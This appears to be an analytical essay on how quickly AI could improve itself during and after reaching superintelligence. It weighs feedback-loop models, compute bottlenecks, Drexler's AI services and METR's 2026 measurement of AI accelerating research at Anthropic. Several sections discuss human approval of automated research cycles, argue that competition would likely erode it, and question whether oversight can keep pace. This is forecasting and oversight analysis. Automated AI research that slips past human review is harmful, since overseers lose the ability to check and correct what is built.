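The gap between 1.2 and 4 comes mostly from a disagreement about what counts as an improvement. Davidson's data mainly measure efficiency, such as how much less computing power 2025 algorithms need to match a 2015 AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also measure how much more computing power 2015 algorithms would need to match a 2025 AI. That number could be far larger, or even infinite, because old methods may not reach some new abilities at any scale. They compare this to Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for new abilities, but they think this is too small an increase.

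Efficiency alone understates r, since a smarter AI can do research that any number of weaker ones could not. But the loop depends on how much a new ability speeds up AI research, which might be a great deal or hardly at all, so an infinite advantage at one task does not make r infinite. The eight researchers were asked about the speed of research, but only about differences between humans.

The AI Futures Project later tried to measure this more directly. Its December 2025 model estimates how fast AIs' research taste improves, using data on how quickly AIs have moved through the human range on various tests. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of the multiplier would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple formula. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least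 as fast as in AI 2027's model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Progress in the full model is faster than these figures suggest because it also includes better coding and a growing supply of chips. Still, the group's central estimate for software alone had moved from strong acceleration to slight deceleration within eight months.

New evidence in November 2026 shifted opinion back. Davidson saw METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up research as a strong reason to expect full automation soon, but only a moderate reason to expect the loop to accelerate afterward. AI can become useful to researchers sooner than expected even if ideas run out as fast as expected. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model by Davidson reaches superintelligence in about a year if the loop can accelerate on software alone.

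### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that the part of a job that gets no faster limits the speed of the whole. If a tenth of the work gets no faster, the whole job can get at most ten times faster. Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* uses this rule to argue against the large multipliers. Besides experiments, AI research includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and many other activities. If AI transforms 190 out of 200 activities but gives little help with the other ten, and those ten make up 1% of the work, research can go at most a hundred times faster. For a multiplier of 2,000, such activities would have to make up less than 0.05% of the work.

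Kokotajlo and Lifland answered in their forecast that an AI can more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments, without running them any faster, even if running experiments takes half of the researchers' time. Newman objected that this works only where better choices can make up for a bottleneck, and that in many AI research activities they can't.

In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher is defined as doing everything the best human researchers do, thirty times faster, so no part of the work is left at human speed. Even if it were no better than humans at Newman's ten activities, and extra copies were useless there, it would still do them thirty times faster, so the limit would be 3,000 instead of 100. Newman accepted that his argument had rested largely on a misunderstanding of the milestones,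 and agreed that his real disagreement was about how long it takes to reach them. Greenblatt thought that AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its estimates of human research time somewhat too long, and that the takeoff would be slightly slower overall.

Amdahl's law mostly fails as an objection to fast progress after superintelligence, because a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at every cognitive task. But some of the delay in research does not come from thinking.

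Newman's later article in Second Thoughts, *When Decades Become Days*, describes how the self-driving car company Waymo rented a parking lot beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, where its cars honked at one another in the middle of the night. Its engineers had evidently not foreseen this and learned of it only by running many cars in a real city. AI 2027 leaves no time for such lessons, so its AI has to become superhuman at business strategy without running many businesses, and at biology with little help from biologists. Newman also breaks down how AI might reach a multiplier of 2,500. It could choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid the bugs that ruin half of all experiments, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power. He thinks any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

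The need for real-world experience should slow the loop less than it slows the spread of AI skills to other fields, because a company can test inside a data centre whether an AI is better at AI research. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson argues that the loop would continue even if data were scarce or AI excelled only in the lab. If he is right, AI could become vastly better at improving AI while its abilities in medicine or politics improved more slowly.

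### Experiments need chips

A more serious objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and better software does not add chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has pressed this point. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the argument, r is probably near or below 1 once the need for experiments and data is taken into account; if r starts above 1, it soon drops below, and the loop improves software less than tenfold before slowing down.

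To include this in the feedback model, suppose that doubling S multiplies the speed of research by 2^a, where a is less than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so the loop accelerates only if r times a is more than 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a researcher who thinks ten times faster has a tenth of the computing power for each thought and so works at 40% efficiency, which makes progress four times faster overall. Since 4 is about 10^0.6, a is about 0.6, and r would have to be more than 1.67 for the loop to accelerate. Each doubling would take 1.17 times as long as the last with r = 1.2, 0.93 times as long with r = 2, and 0.78 times as long with r = 4.

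So the objection could reverse Davidson's conclusion but not AI 2027's. Applying it in full to his estimate of 1.2 may count some of the penalty twice, though, because he and his co-author had already adjusted that kind of estimate for several complications.

Better algorithms and better-chosen experiments could also ease the shortage of chips. Eth and Davidson note that such algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs. After a tenfold improvement, an experiment that needs a thousand chips today would need only a hundred, so the same data centre could run ten times as many. They expect limited chips and long training runs to slow the loop but think it could still accelerate. Greenblatt puts more weight on choosing better experiments. He guesses that the best researcher at an AI company gets about ten times as much out of its chips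 as the median one. An AI twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median would then get a hundred times as much as the best. The survey of eight researchers implies a gain of only about tenfold.

Experiments that use less computing power help only if small tests show what will work in large systems. Many algorithms help little at small scale and a lot at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips could miss such designs. Extrapolating from past progress may also overestimate what software alone can do, because some of that progress came from the growth in computing power that made the algorithms useful.

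Davidson agrees that this counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small. He reasons that AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and that computing power does not grow enough in that time to distort the result much. This is a guess about private data, which he wants the companies to publish. Until they do, the experiment-compute objection is the best reason to doubt that software progress could keep accelerating without more chips.

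### How much room is left

If software is already close to the best it can be, a large r will not keep progress accelerating for long. Epoch AI's GATE model, which simulates how automation spreads through the economy, assumes by default that software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as today's. An economic model that Davidson published in 2023 allows a factor of 10^12. Kokotajlo and Lifland think 10,000 is far too low.

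The two ceilings are about 13 and 40 doublings away. If r is above 1, the difference hardly affects how long the loop takes. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would reach the lower ceiling in 7.2 months and the higher one in 9.1. The ceiling mainly determines how far AI gets, and it matters most after superintelligence, because some of the possible improvement will already have been made by then. If superintelligence itself required a thousandfold improvement in software, only a further tenfold improvement would be possible under GATE's ceiling, compared with a billionfold under the ceiling in Davidson's model.

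Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that AI could become much better than the best human researchers at choosing experiments. The best humans are several times better at this than the median researcher, with no sign of levelling off at the top. They speculate that a population a thousand or a million times larger would include someone about ten times better than anyone alive. Human brains are also a small sample of possible minds, since an AI can have a different size, structure or way of learning. This is a good argument against a ceiling just above the best human, but it gives little indication of whether AI could become a hundred times better or a billion times better.

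*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a Forethought paper by Davidson and Houlden, tries to quantify this acceleration. To estimate the limits of AI efficiency, the researchers interviewed people about ways in which AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large they thought the gains would be. In a discussion of the paper, one of the researchers called these limits especially speculative. He accepted that the true range was much wider than the one in their simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

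One estimate of the ceiling uses a rule called Chinchilla scaling, which describes how to divide a computing budget between the size of a language model and the amount of data it learns from. By this rule, human brains are large for the little data they learn from, and an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman, also of Forethought, doubts the estimate. His doubt seems justified, since the rule comes from experiments on language models and nobody has tested it anywhere near such extremes. Forethought's current estimate of how far the loop could run is therefore a wide range of expert guesses, and its researchers disagree about parts of it.

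### A new learning method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for a faster takeoff without relying on r. In October 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, 330,000 copies of the company's best AI think at 57 times human speed, which adds up to about 1.6 million person-years of thought in one month. Most of that is presumably spent on inventing superintelligence. Byrnes doubts that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can become superintelligent. But once researchers find a different learning method that can, he expects only dozens or hundreds of person-years of work between the first useful version and superintelligence.

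A commenter suggested that the large number reflects the world's complexity, since a superintelligence has to master metallurgy, politics and everything else. Byrnes replied that a sufficiently good learning method would pick up such knowledge by itself, without researchers building it in piece by piece. He pointed out that language models can answer textbook questions about injection-moulding machines, though nobody designed them to, and that humans can operate those machines with brains that evolved on the savannah.

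A member of the AI 2027 team replied that the 1.6 million figure is misleading, because so many researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. If 330,000 copies are worth only as much as 100 researchers working fifty times faster, the month's work equals about 250 years for a team of 100. The team would also have only one month's worth of computing power for experiments. The AI 2027 team member thought the gap would take at least thousands of person-years to close, and put Byrnes's picture at roughly the 95th percentile for speed.

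The discount for parallel work narrows the gap between the two but does not close it. At 57 times human speed, 100 copies would do 100 person-years of work in under a week. The time needed to train the new system would then matter more than the research, as Byrnes acknowledges. Byrnes offered the estimate as an opinion, without a derivation, so it is hard to give it much weight. But it does expose a weakness in the feedback model, whose smooth curve with a constant r cannot represent a discovery that opens up a new supply of easy improvements. Such a discovery could come before superintelligence, as Byrnes expects, or after it, when far better researchers would be looking.

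### The model after superintelligence

The feedback model can be extended past the end of the takeoff forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply that r is already falling by then. It is 4 between the median researcher and the SAR. From the SAR to the SIAR, effort grows 2.25-fold and the multiplier tenfold, which implies an r of 2.8. On the last step, effort grows from about 34 years to 129 and the multiplier eightfold, which implies an r of 1.6. One would expect this decline as the easy ideas run out, and Kokotajlo and Lifland deliberately allowed for it.

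At superintelligence, then, past research totals 129 human years, and AI adds 2,000 more per calendar year. In the scenario, the multiplier takes about seven more years to rise 500-fold, to a million. In the model, the time for the same rise varies considerably with r.

| r after superintelligence | Time for the multiplier to rise from 2,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5 weeks |
| 1.2 | 11 weeks |
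| 1 | 5 months |
| 0.8 | 14 months |
| 0.62 | 7.5 years |

To match the scenario, r would have to drop from 1.6 to little more than 0.6 as soon as superintelligence arrived. That could happen if software were close to a ceiling, but then the multiplier would be unlikely to reach a million. So the slow progress that AI 2027 projects after 2027 does not follow from the theory it uses for progress before then. Even a loop that is losing speed, with r = 0.8, would finish in a sixth of the time the scenario projects. This is because AI would do about fifteen times as much research in the first year after superintelligence as humans and AI had done in all the years before.

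The times in the table are too short because they ignore the shortage of chips for experiments and the time needed to train each new system. Including these would probably turn the weeks into months. The times also depend on the multiplier of 2,000, which comes from a handful of survey answers. If the true multiplier were 200, every time in the table for a 500-fold rise would be ten times longer, and with r = 0.8 the rise would take twelve years.

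All the evidence about r comes from AI at or below human level, so we don't know whether r would still be near 1 at this point. If it is, and if software has room to improve, the gap between the first superintelligence and a much stronger one should be about six months, as in AI 2027, or less. The chance of this is substantial, but the AI Futures Project's 38% for acceleration through research taste alone is only a rough guide, because it describes an earlier stage and excludes new chips.

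S measures only how well AI does AI research. A thousandfold rise in S might make an AI a thousand times cheaper to run, or it might give the AI abilities that no human has. These outcomes would have very different consequences for engineering. If the loop ran to its limit within months, the designers of robots and factories would have the best software that existing chips can support almost from the start of their work, and how fast they could build would then depend on the machines.

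## Conceptual argument: whether Drexler's AI services would slow progress

The feedback model counts research labour and gives the same result whether one AI or thousands of separate programs supply it. AI 2027, however, centres on a few powerful models with goals of their own. Some readers prefer Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI and infer from it that progress would be slower. Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI would consist of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), many systems that each do a particular kind of task. One might translate books, another might design aircraft, and others would develop new services.

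Under CAIS, a collection of AI services can be superintelligent even if no single system is. The collection is superintelligent once, for any cognitive task, it contains or can quickly produce a service that far outperforms people.

### How services would improve AI

Drexler pointed out that AI research is already a set of loosely connected technical jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and that none of them needs a system that can do everything. If AI can take over any of these jobs, it can eventually take over all of them. He was arguing against an older idea, in which a general-purpose agent rewrites its own code to become more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to rewrite itself again.

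One cycle of improvement might then go as follows:

1. A proposing service, trained on the results of past experiments, suggests a thousand changes to a training method.
2. A coding service turns each suggestion into a working program.
3. A testing service uses each program to train a small model and measures how well the model performs.
4. A selecting service discards the failures, orders larger tests of the promising changes and picks the best one.
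5. A deploying service adds the winner to a shared library, and development services use it to build better versions of the other services, including the one that made the suggestions.

No service changes itself during the cycle. The proposing service stays the same until the development services replace it with a new version. In Drexler's words, "stable systems build stable systems". Each cycle can still improve the next, because a better proposing service makes better suggestions. Eth and Davidson's paper for Forethought describes nearly the same steps, from research question to refined system, so a chain of services can drive the software feedback loop just as an agent can.

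### Why the picture looks slow

Scott Alexander's 2019 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex suggests that progress would be slower with AI services. In his account, services would solve particular research problems, but human researchers would still have to apply the solutions and build something new. He thinks automating every part of AI research would be possible in theory, but would be "a weird idiosyncratic project" and nobody's first choice.

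CAIS seems to imply delay in other ways too. A service stops when it finishes its bounded task, whereas an agent trying to become more capable would start on the next improvement unprompted. People choose the services' goals, which they do slowly. Someone also has to make the services work together, which can take longer than building them.

Alexander's reading doesn't fit Drexler's report very well. Drexler expected "asymptotically recursive improvement" of AI technology in distributed systems, at a pace that "has no obvious limits". He thought people would have to supply the fundamental ideas for some time, but that faster testing of their ideas would speed up research long before full automation. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that progress would eventually need fewer and fewer human insights.

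Drexler uses "asymptotically" loosely. When someone at the talk asked what it meant, he replied that he was probably "abusing the term" and meant growing scope and ability up to some arbitrary limit. In his report, he makes no assumption about how quickly AI takes over each research task. He is therefore a good authority against the view that AI services rule out recursive improvement, but his phrase is not evidence that the improvement would be fast.

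### The argument that services need not be slower

The argument has four premises. First, AI improves because research tasks get done. Second, services can do all of those tasks, including choosing the next one and combining the results. Third, the length of a research cycle depends on how long its steps take and how many of them wait for people, whether or not a single system performs them all. Fourth, developers use each improvement as soon as it works, so the next cycle benefits from it. If these premises are true, a fully automated chain of services would improve AI as fast as an equally capable agent would.

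The claim that services can do every task is the hardest to check. Drexler's best examples in 2018 were narrow. AI systems had begun to beat human designers at assembling the building blocks of neural networks. A senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns, would require human judgement, but a DeepMind paper then showed a program outperforming people at it. Neither advance transformed the field, probably because, as Drexler argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, removing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would bring a revolution.

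Experts disagree about how close that revolution is. Those at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, differed on how likely highly automated AI research was. Some people regard AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even fully automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every field. These are real doubts about fast progress, but they apply to a single agent as much as to a set of services.

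The premise about cycle length holds only if services are easy to combine. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a June 2025 essay, Drexler accepts that the overhead of coordinating specialised models had often outweighed their benefits, but he thinks this barrier is now falling because AI can do the coordinating. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, he expects complex integration work to shrink from years of human effort to months or weeks. Biomni shows that one model can manage a large collection of tools, but not that the collection does research faster than a single, more capable model would.

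Specialisation could also save computing power. The computing power needed to train a language model rises roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model also needs proportionally more data. By Drexler's arithmetic, the computing power used to train one model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. The smaller models also take less computing power to run, which would help if a shortage of chips for experiments were holding research back. But a hundred mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher has, and Drexler's figures measure computing requirements and capacity, not the quality of research.

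Drexler said in his talk that developers "will pounce on" advances in learning algorithms, and they have an obvious incentive to do so. But a new training method can't improve a large model until someone trains one with it, which can take months. Services might adopt advances faster, since developers can retrain one specialist and leave the rest alone. In his 2025 essay, Drexler suggests that specialised models could be updated in days and that the whole development loop could eventually shrink from months to hours, provided that performance is easy to measure and the risks are low. The advantage is smaller if the specialists are all adapted from one large general model, because the biggest gains still depend on the next version of that model.

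The figure of hours deserves little weight as a forecast. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent writing, points to an evaluation of the 30-year predictions that seven futurists made in 1995. Drexler came last, having predicted uploaded minds by 2026, among other things. But his account of how the loop works doesn't depend on how well he predicts dates.

### When a person approves every cycle

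Suppose the services take ten days to complete a cycle, and a person then spends four hours checking the proposed change before the next cycle can begin. Reviewers work in shifts, so no change waits overnight. The table shows what happens if the services become faster but the review does not.

| Time the services take | Length of the whole cycle | Cycles per year | Share of the cycle spent on approval |
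|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 244 hours | 36 | 2% |
| 1 day | 28 hours | 313 | 14% |
| 2.4 hours | 6.4 hours | 1,369 | 63% |
| 14 minutes | 4.2 hours | 2,066 | 94% |
| 9 seconds | 4.0 hours | 2,189 | 99.9% |

From the first row to the last, the services become almost 100,000 times faster, but the cycle becomes only 61 times faster. Amdahl's law applies again here, because the reviewer gets no faster. Making the services instantaneous would add only about one more cycle a year.

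The delay also loses more progress as AI improves. At the progress multiplier of 2,000 that AI 2027 assigns to the first superintelligence, four idle hours mean losing as much progress as human researchers would make in eleven months. At a multiplier of a million, they mean losing more than 450 years' worth.

Still, a slow review might slow research less than the table suggests. The services could use the four hours to run more experiments, so that each change they submit is a bigger improvement. They could also keep building on the unapproved version and discard the new work if the reviewer rejects that version. The review would then delay the release of new systems but hardly delay the research.

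A company could also review the work in batches. A thousand nine-second cycles take two and a half hours, and a four-hour review of the whole batch brings the total to six and a half. That allows about 1.3 million cycles a year, roughly 600 times as many as before, but the reviewer has an average of 14 seconds for each cycle.

In his report, Drexler distinguishes three ways people can be involved: participating in the research, guiding it by setting goals and judging results, or monitoring it and stepping in when something looks wrong. Only participation puts people in the loop, where the research has to wait for them. Guidance and monitoring can happen alongside the research, so he concludes that human oversight need not slow the improvement of basic AI technology.

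This works only if people can follow what they are monitoring. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether oversight can keep pace with faster AI research, and proposes ways to measure this. If oversight can't keep pace, a company has to choose between slowing down and knowing less about what its services are building.

### Whether competition would remove the approval step

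Drexler expects leaders to keep control of strategic decisions even under heavy competition. Such decisions are rare and important, there is usually time to make them, and an AI that can decide well can also give a person good options. He expects people to hand over to AI the decisions in which speed matters more, as in missile guidance and financial trading.

Approving a change to a training method two thousand times a year looks much more like the second kind of decision. By Drexler's own reasoning, companies would probably stop approving each cycle and keep control of larger questions, such as what to build and when to release it. In the example above, a company that approved every cycle would complete one cycle for every 600 that a rival completed by reviewing in batches.

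The leading companies already plan to remove people from much of AI development. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, every frontier lab publicly aims to build agents that create their own successors. OpenAI then hoped to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated research workforce within about two years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that full autonomy is not inevitable.

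Approval could remain in place if a law or treaty bound every serious competitor, if the leader had time to spare, or if a company feared its own AI more than it feared its rivals, as in AI 2027's slowdown ending. In each case, a rule or a choice would cause the delay, and it would delay a single agent by the same four hours. Services might make such a rule easier to enforce, because people can inspect the work wherever one service passes it to another, but CAIS does not oblige anyone to impose the delay.

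### Whether services are only a stage on the way to agents

A different objection is that general agents will outperform assembled services. Alexander thought that if services were less effective than agents, there would eventually be pressure to build agents. But Drexler argues that anyone who could build a self-improving agent could more easily use the same technology to build services, and that the agent would offer nothing valuable that the services lacked.

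The success of large general models has weakened part of Drexler's case. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, criticises the impression the report left that developers would train a separate model for each task. Training separate models would spread automation over a long period, starting with the cheapest tasks. In the essay's hypothetical example, if every task costs $1 trillion to automate from scratch, a thousand tasks cost $1,000 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all thousand cost only about $2 trillion.

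The numbers are invented, but they show why progress could be sudden even if AI never becomes a single agent. Most of the effort comes before AI can do the first task, and the other tasks then follow quickly. The essay still predicts some specialisation, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Drexler acknowledged in 2025 that he had had "no idea" how strong and general language models would become, though he thinks his broader picture has held up.

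Services would slow progress only if they were worse than agents at AI research and something prevented companies from switching, such as a ban on agents or a shared fear of them. Without such a barrier, competing companies would have a reason to switch to the faster agents, and CAIS would be a stage on the way to agents. Drexler wants people to choose services partly because he thinks they are safer. Nobody has compared services and agents at AI research using systems anywhere near superintelligence, so it is unknown whether that choice would slow progress.

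### What today's teams of agents resemble

Present systems have features of both. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a January 2026 summary of two years of essays, Drexler argues that AI has been moving in the direction he expected. He writes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that what people call "agentic" AI mostly organises work on particular tasks. For large projects, he recommends that several AI systems propose competing plans, people choose among them with AI advice, and specialised systems carry out the parts of the chosen plan.

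One commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* saw the opposite trend, toward one huge system that acts as a unit, and thought GPT-4 was already more unified than a reader of Drexler would have expected. The two descriptions are compatible, because copies of one general model can fill many roles. Bownds (2026) summarises a paper that finds something like a group discussion even inside a single model, where strong reasoning often emerges from simulated disagreement.

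Today's teams therefore resemble services in how they divide up work, but they also resemble a single agent because one general model often does most of the thinking. The difference matters a great deal for safety, since copies of one model may share the same flaws or aims. It matters much less for speed, since calling a system like Biomni an agent would not make it work faster.

Organising AI as services does not in itself slow the improvement of AI. This removes one reason to expect slow progress after superintelligence, but it doesn't show that progress would be faster than in AI 2027, because diminishing returns and a shortage of chips limit a chain of services just as they limit an agent.

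Human choices could have a larger effect on how fast the physical world changes. Drexler places applications outside the fast research loop and expects many of them to need repeated human involvement, because they affect people directly. Under CAIS, people would divide a project to cure cancer into narrower goals and check them, which might add hours or months. AI could become far more capable while people were still deciding which of its designs to build.

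## Observation: how much AI already speeds up AI research

The feedback model and Drexler's chain of services both assume that better AI speeds up AI research. By late 2026, AI was doing enough of that research for outsiders to check this assumption. The most detailed check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which changed many forecasts that November. It covers only Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

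### What METR measured

METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from AI companies (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026), though the companies give it free use of their models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

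Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. They were very uncertain, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell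 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

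Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration can continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check this finding either.

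Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The agreement between these figures is only weak evidence, since METR relied on Anthropic's data.

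### Five months ahead of AI 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI alone now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Roughly, they take a pace of 1.9 times the historical rate and attribute 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI, which gives 1.72. The AI 2027 scenario reaches the same speed-up five months later.

Reality is ahead of the scenario only in this respect. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In AI 2027, AI takes over coding completely in March 2027, and it is unclear whether real AI will do so by then.

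The speed-up surprised the AI 2027 team. In their previous forecast, published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Why researchers must be far more than 1.7 times as productive

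A company whose staff became 1.7 times as productive would make progress less than 1.7 times as fast, because progress also depends on chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how much more productive the researchers would have to be to make progress 1.7 times as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

An AI's ability depends on its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. Suppose each normally contributes half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

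Better algorithms require both researchers and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If only labour increases, it takes four to nine times as much labour to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. By the same steps, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, and researchers to get four to six times as much done.

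Even that would be enough only at first. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months, researchers may need to be sped up about tenfold, as if each had ten days for every calendar day. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

Attempts to measure researchers' productivity directly give very different answers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Thomas Kwa of METR used the amount of code Anthropic merged per day, which in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2021–2024 level. Kwa (2026)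 concludes that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Greenblatt was more sceptical of an earlier claim by Anthropic that AI had made its staff four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he took this to mean that AI was as useful to the company as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. He considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful at the time.

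Only one of these measurements comes from a randomised experiment. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and it didn't measure the speed-up over working without AI. Still, it suggests that better models speed up at least one kind of AI research, and it doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity.

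### Simple extrapolations and the filtered model

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast from these data when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive. They now define it roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Forecast for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
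| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much each extra index point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model, if software alone can sustain acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

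The first four methods mostly extend a recent trend. The last row comes from the group's full model, which also simulates how automating research speeds up further automation. Lifland and colleagues left the model's settings unchanged but kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. These simulations reach the SAR sooner than the simple trends do, partly because of the extra automation and partly because AI already has better research taste in most of them. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because the speed-up had risen more steeply in many of the fastest simulations.

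The filtered forecast deserves less weight than its sophistication suggests, because it depends on the few unusual simulations that came close to what METR found. Filtering is correct if the model was right and something unlikely happened, but if the model was wrong, the surviving simulations may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons and go wrong again later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistakes but reached no firm conclusions. The simple trends avoid this problem, but they cannot show whether automation will make progress accelerate further.

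Based on all the methods together, the update gives 2027 as the likely year for the SAR. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI) before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. The methods are less independent than they look in the table, because nearly all of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about itself.

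### Superintelligence within a year, if acceleration compounds

Cotra goes further and says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that acceleration compounds, because better AI speeds up researchers more and they then improve AI sooner.

The AI Futures update gives a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The table extends these two figures in three ways to show how much depends on this assumption. It measures progress as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the historical rate.

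| What continues after November 2026 | Pace in November 2027 | Progress in the first year | Progress in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace stays at 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| The whole pace keeps growing by the same percentage | 3.4 | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |
| The part that AI adds (0.2, then 0.7) keeps growing by the same percentage | 9.6 | 4.1 years | 40 years |

The last two rows fit the same two points but differ eightfold in the second year. Two points aren't enough to tell which is right, and the May figure is uncertain. No one knows how many years of ordinary progress separate today's AI from superintelligence, either.

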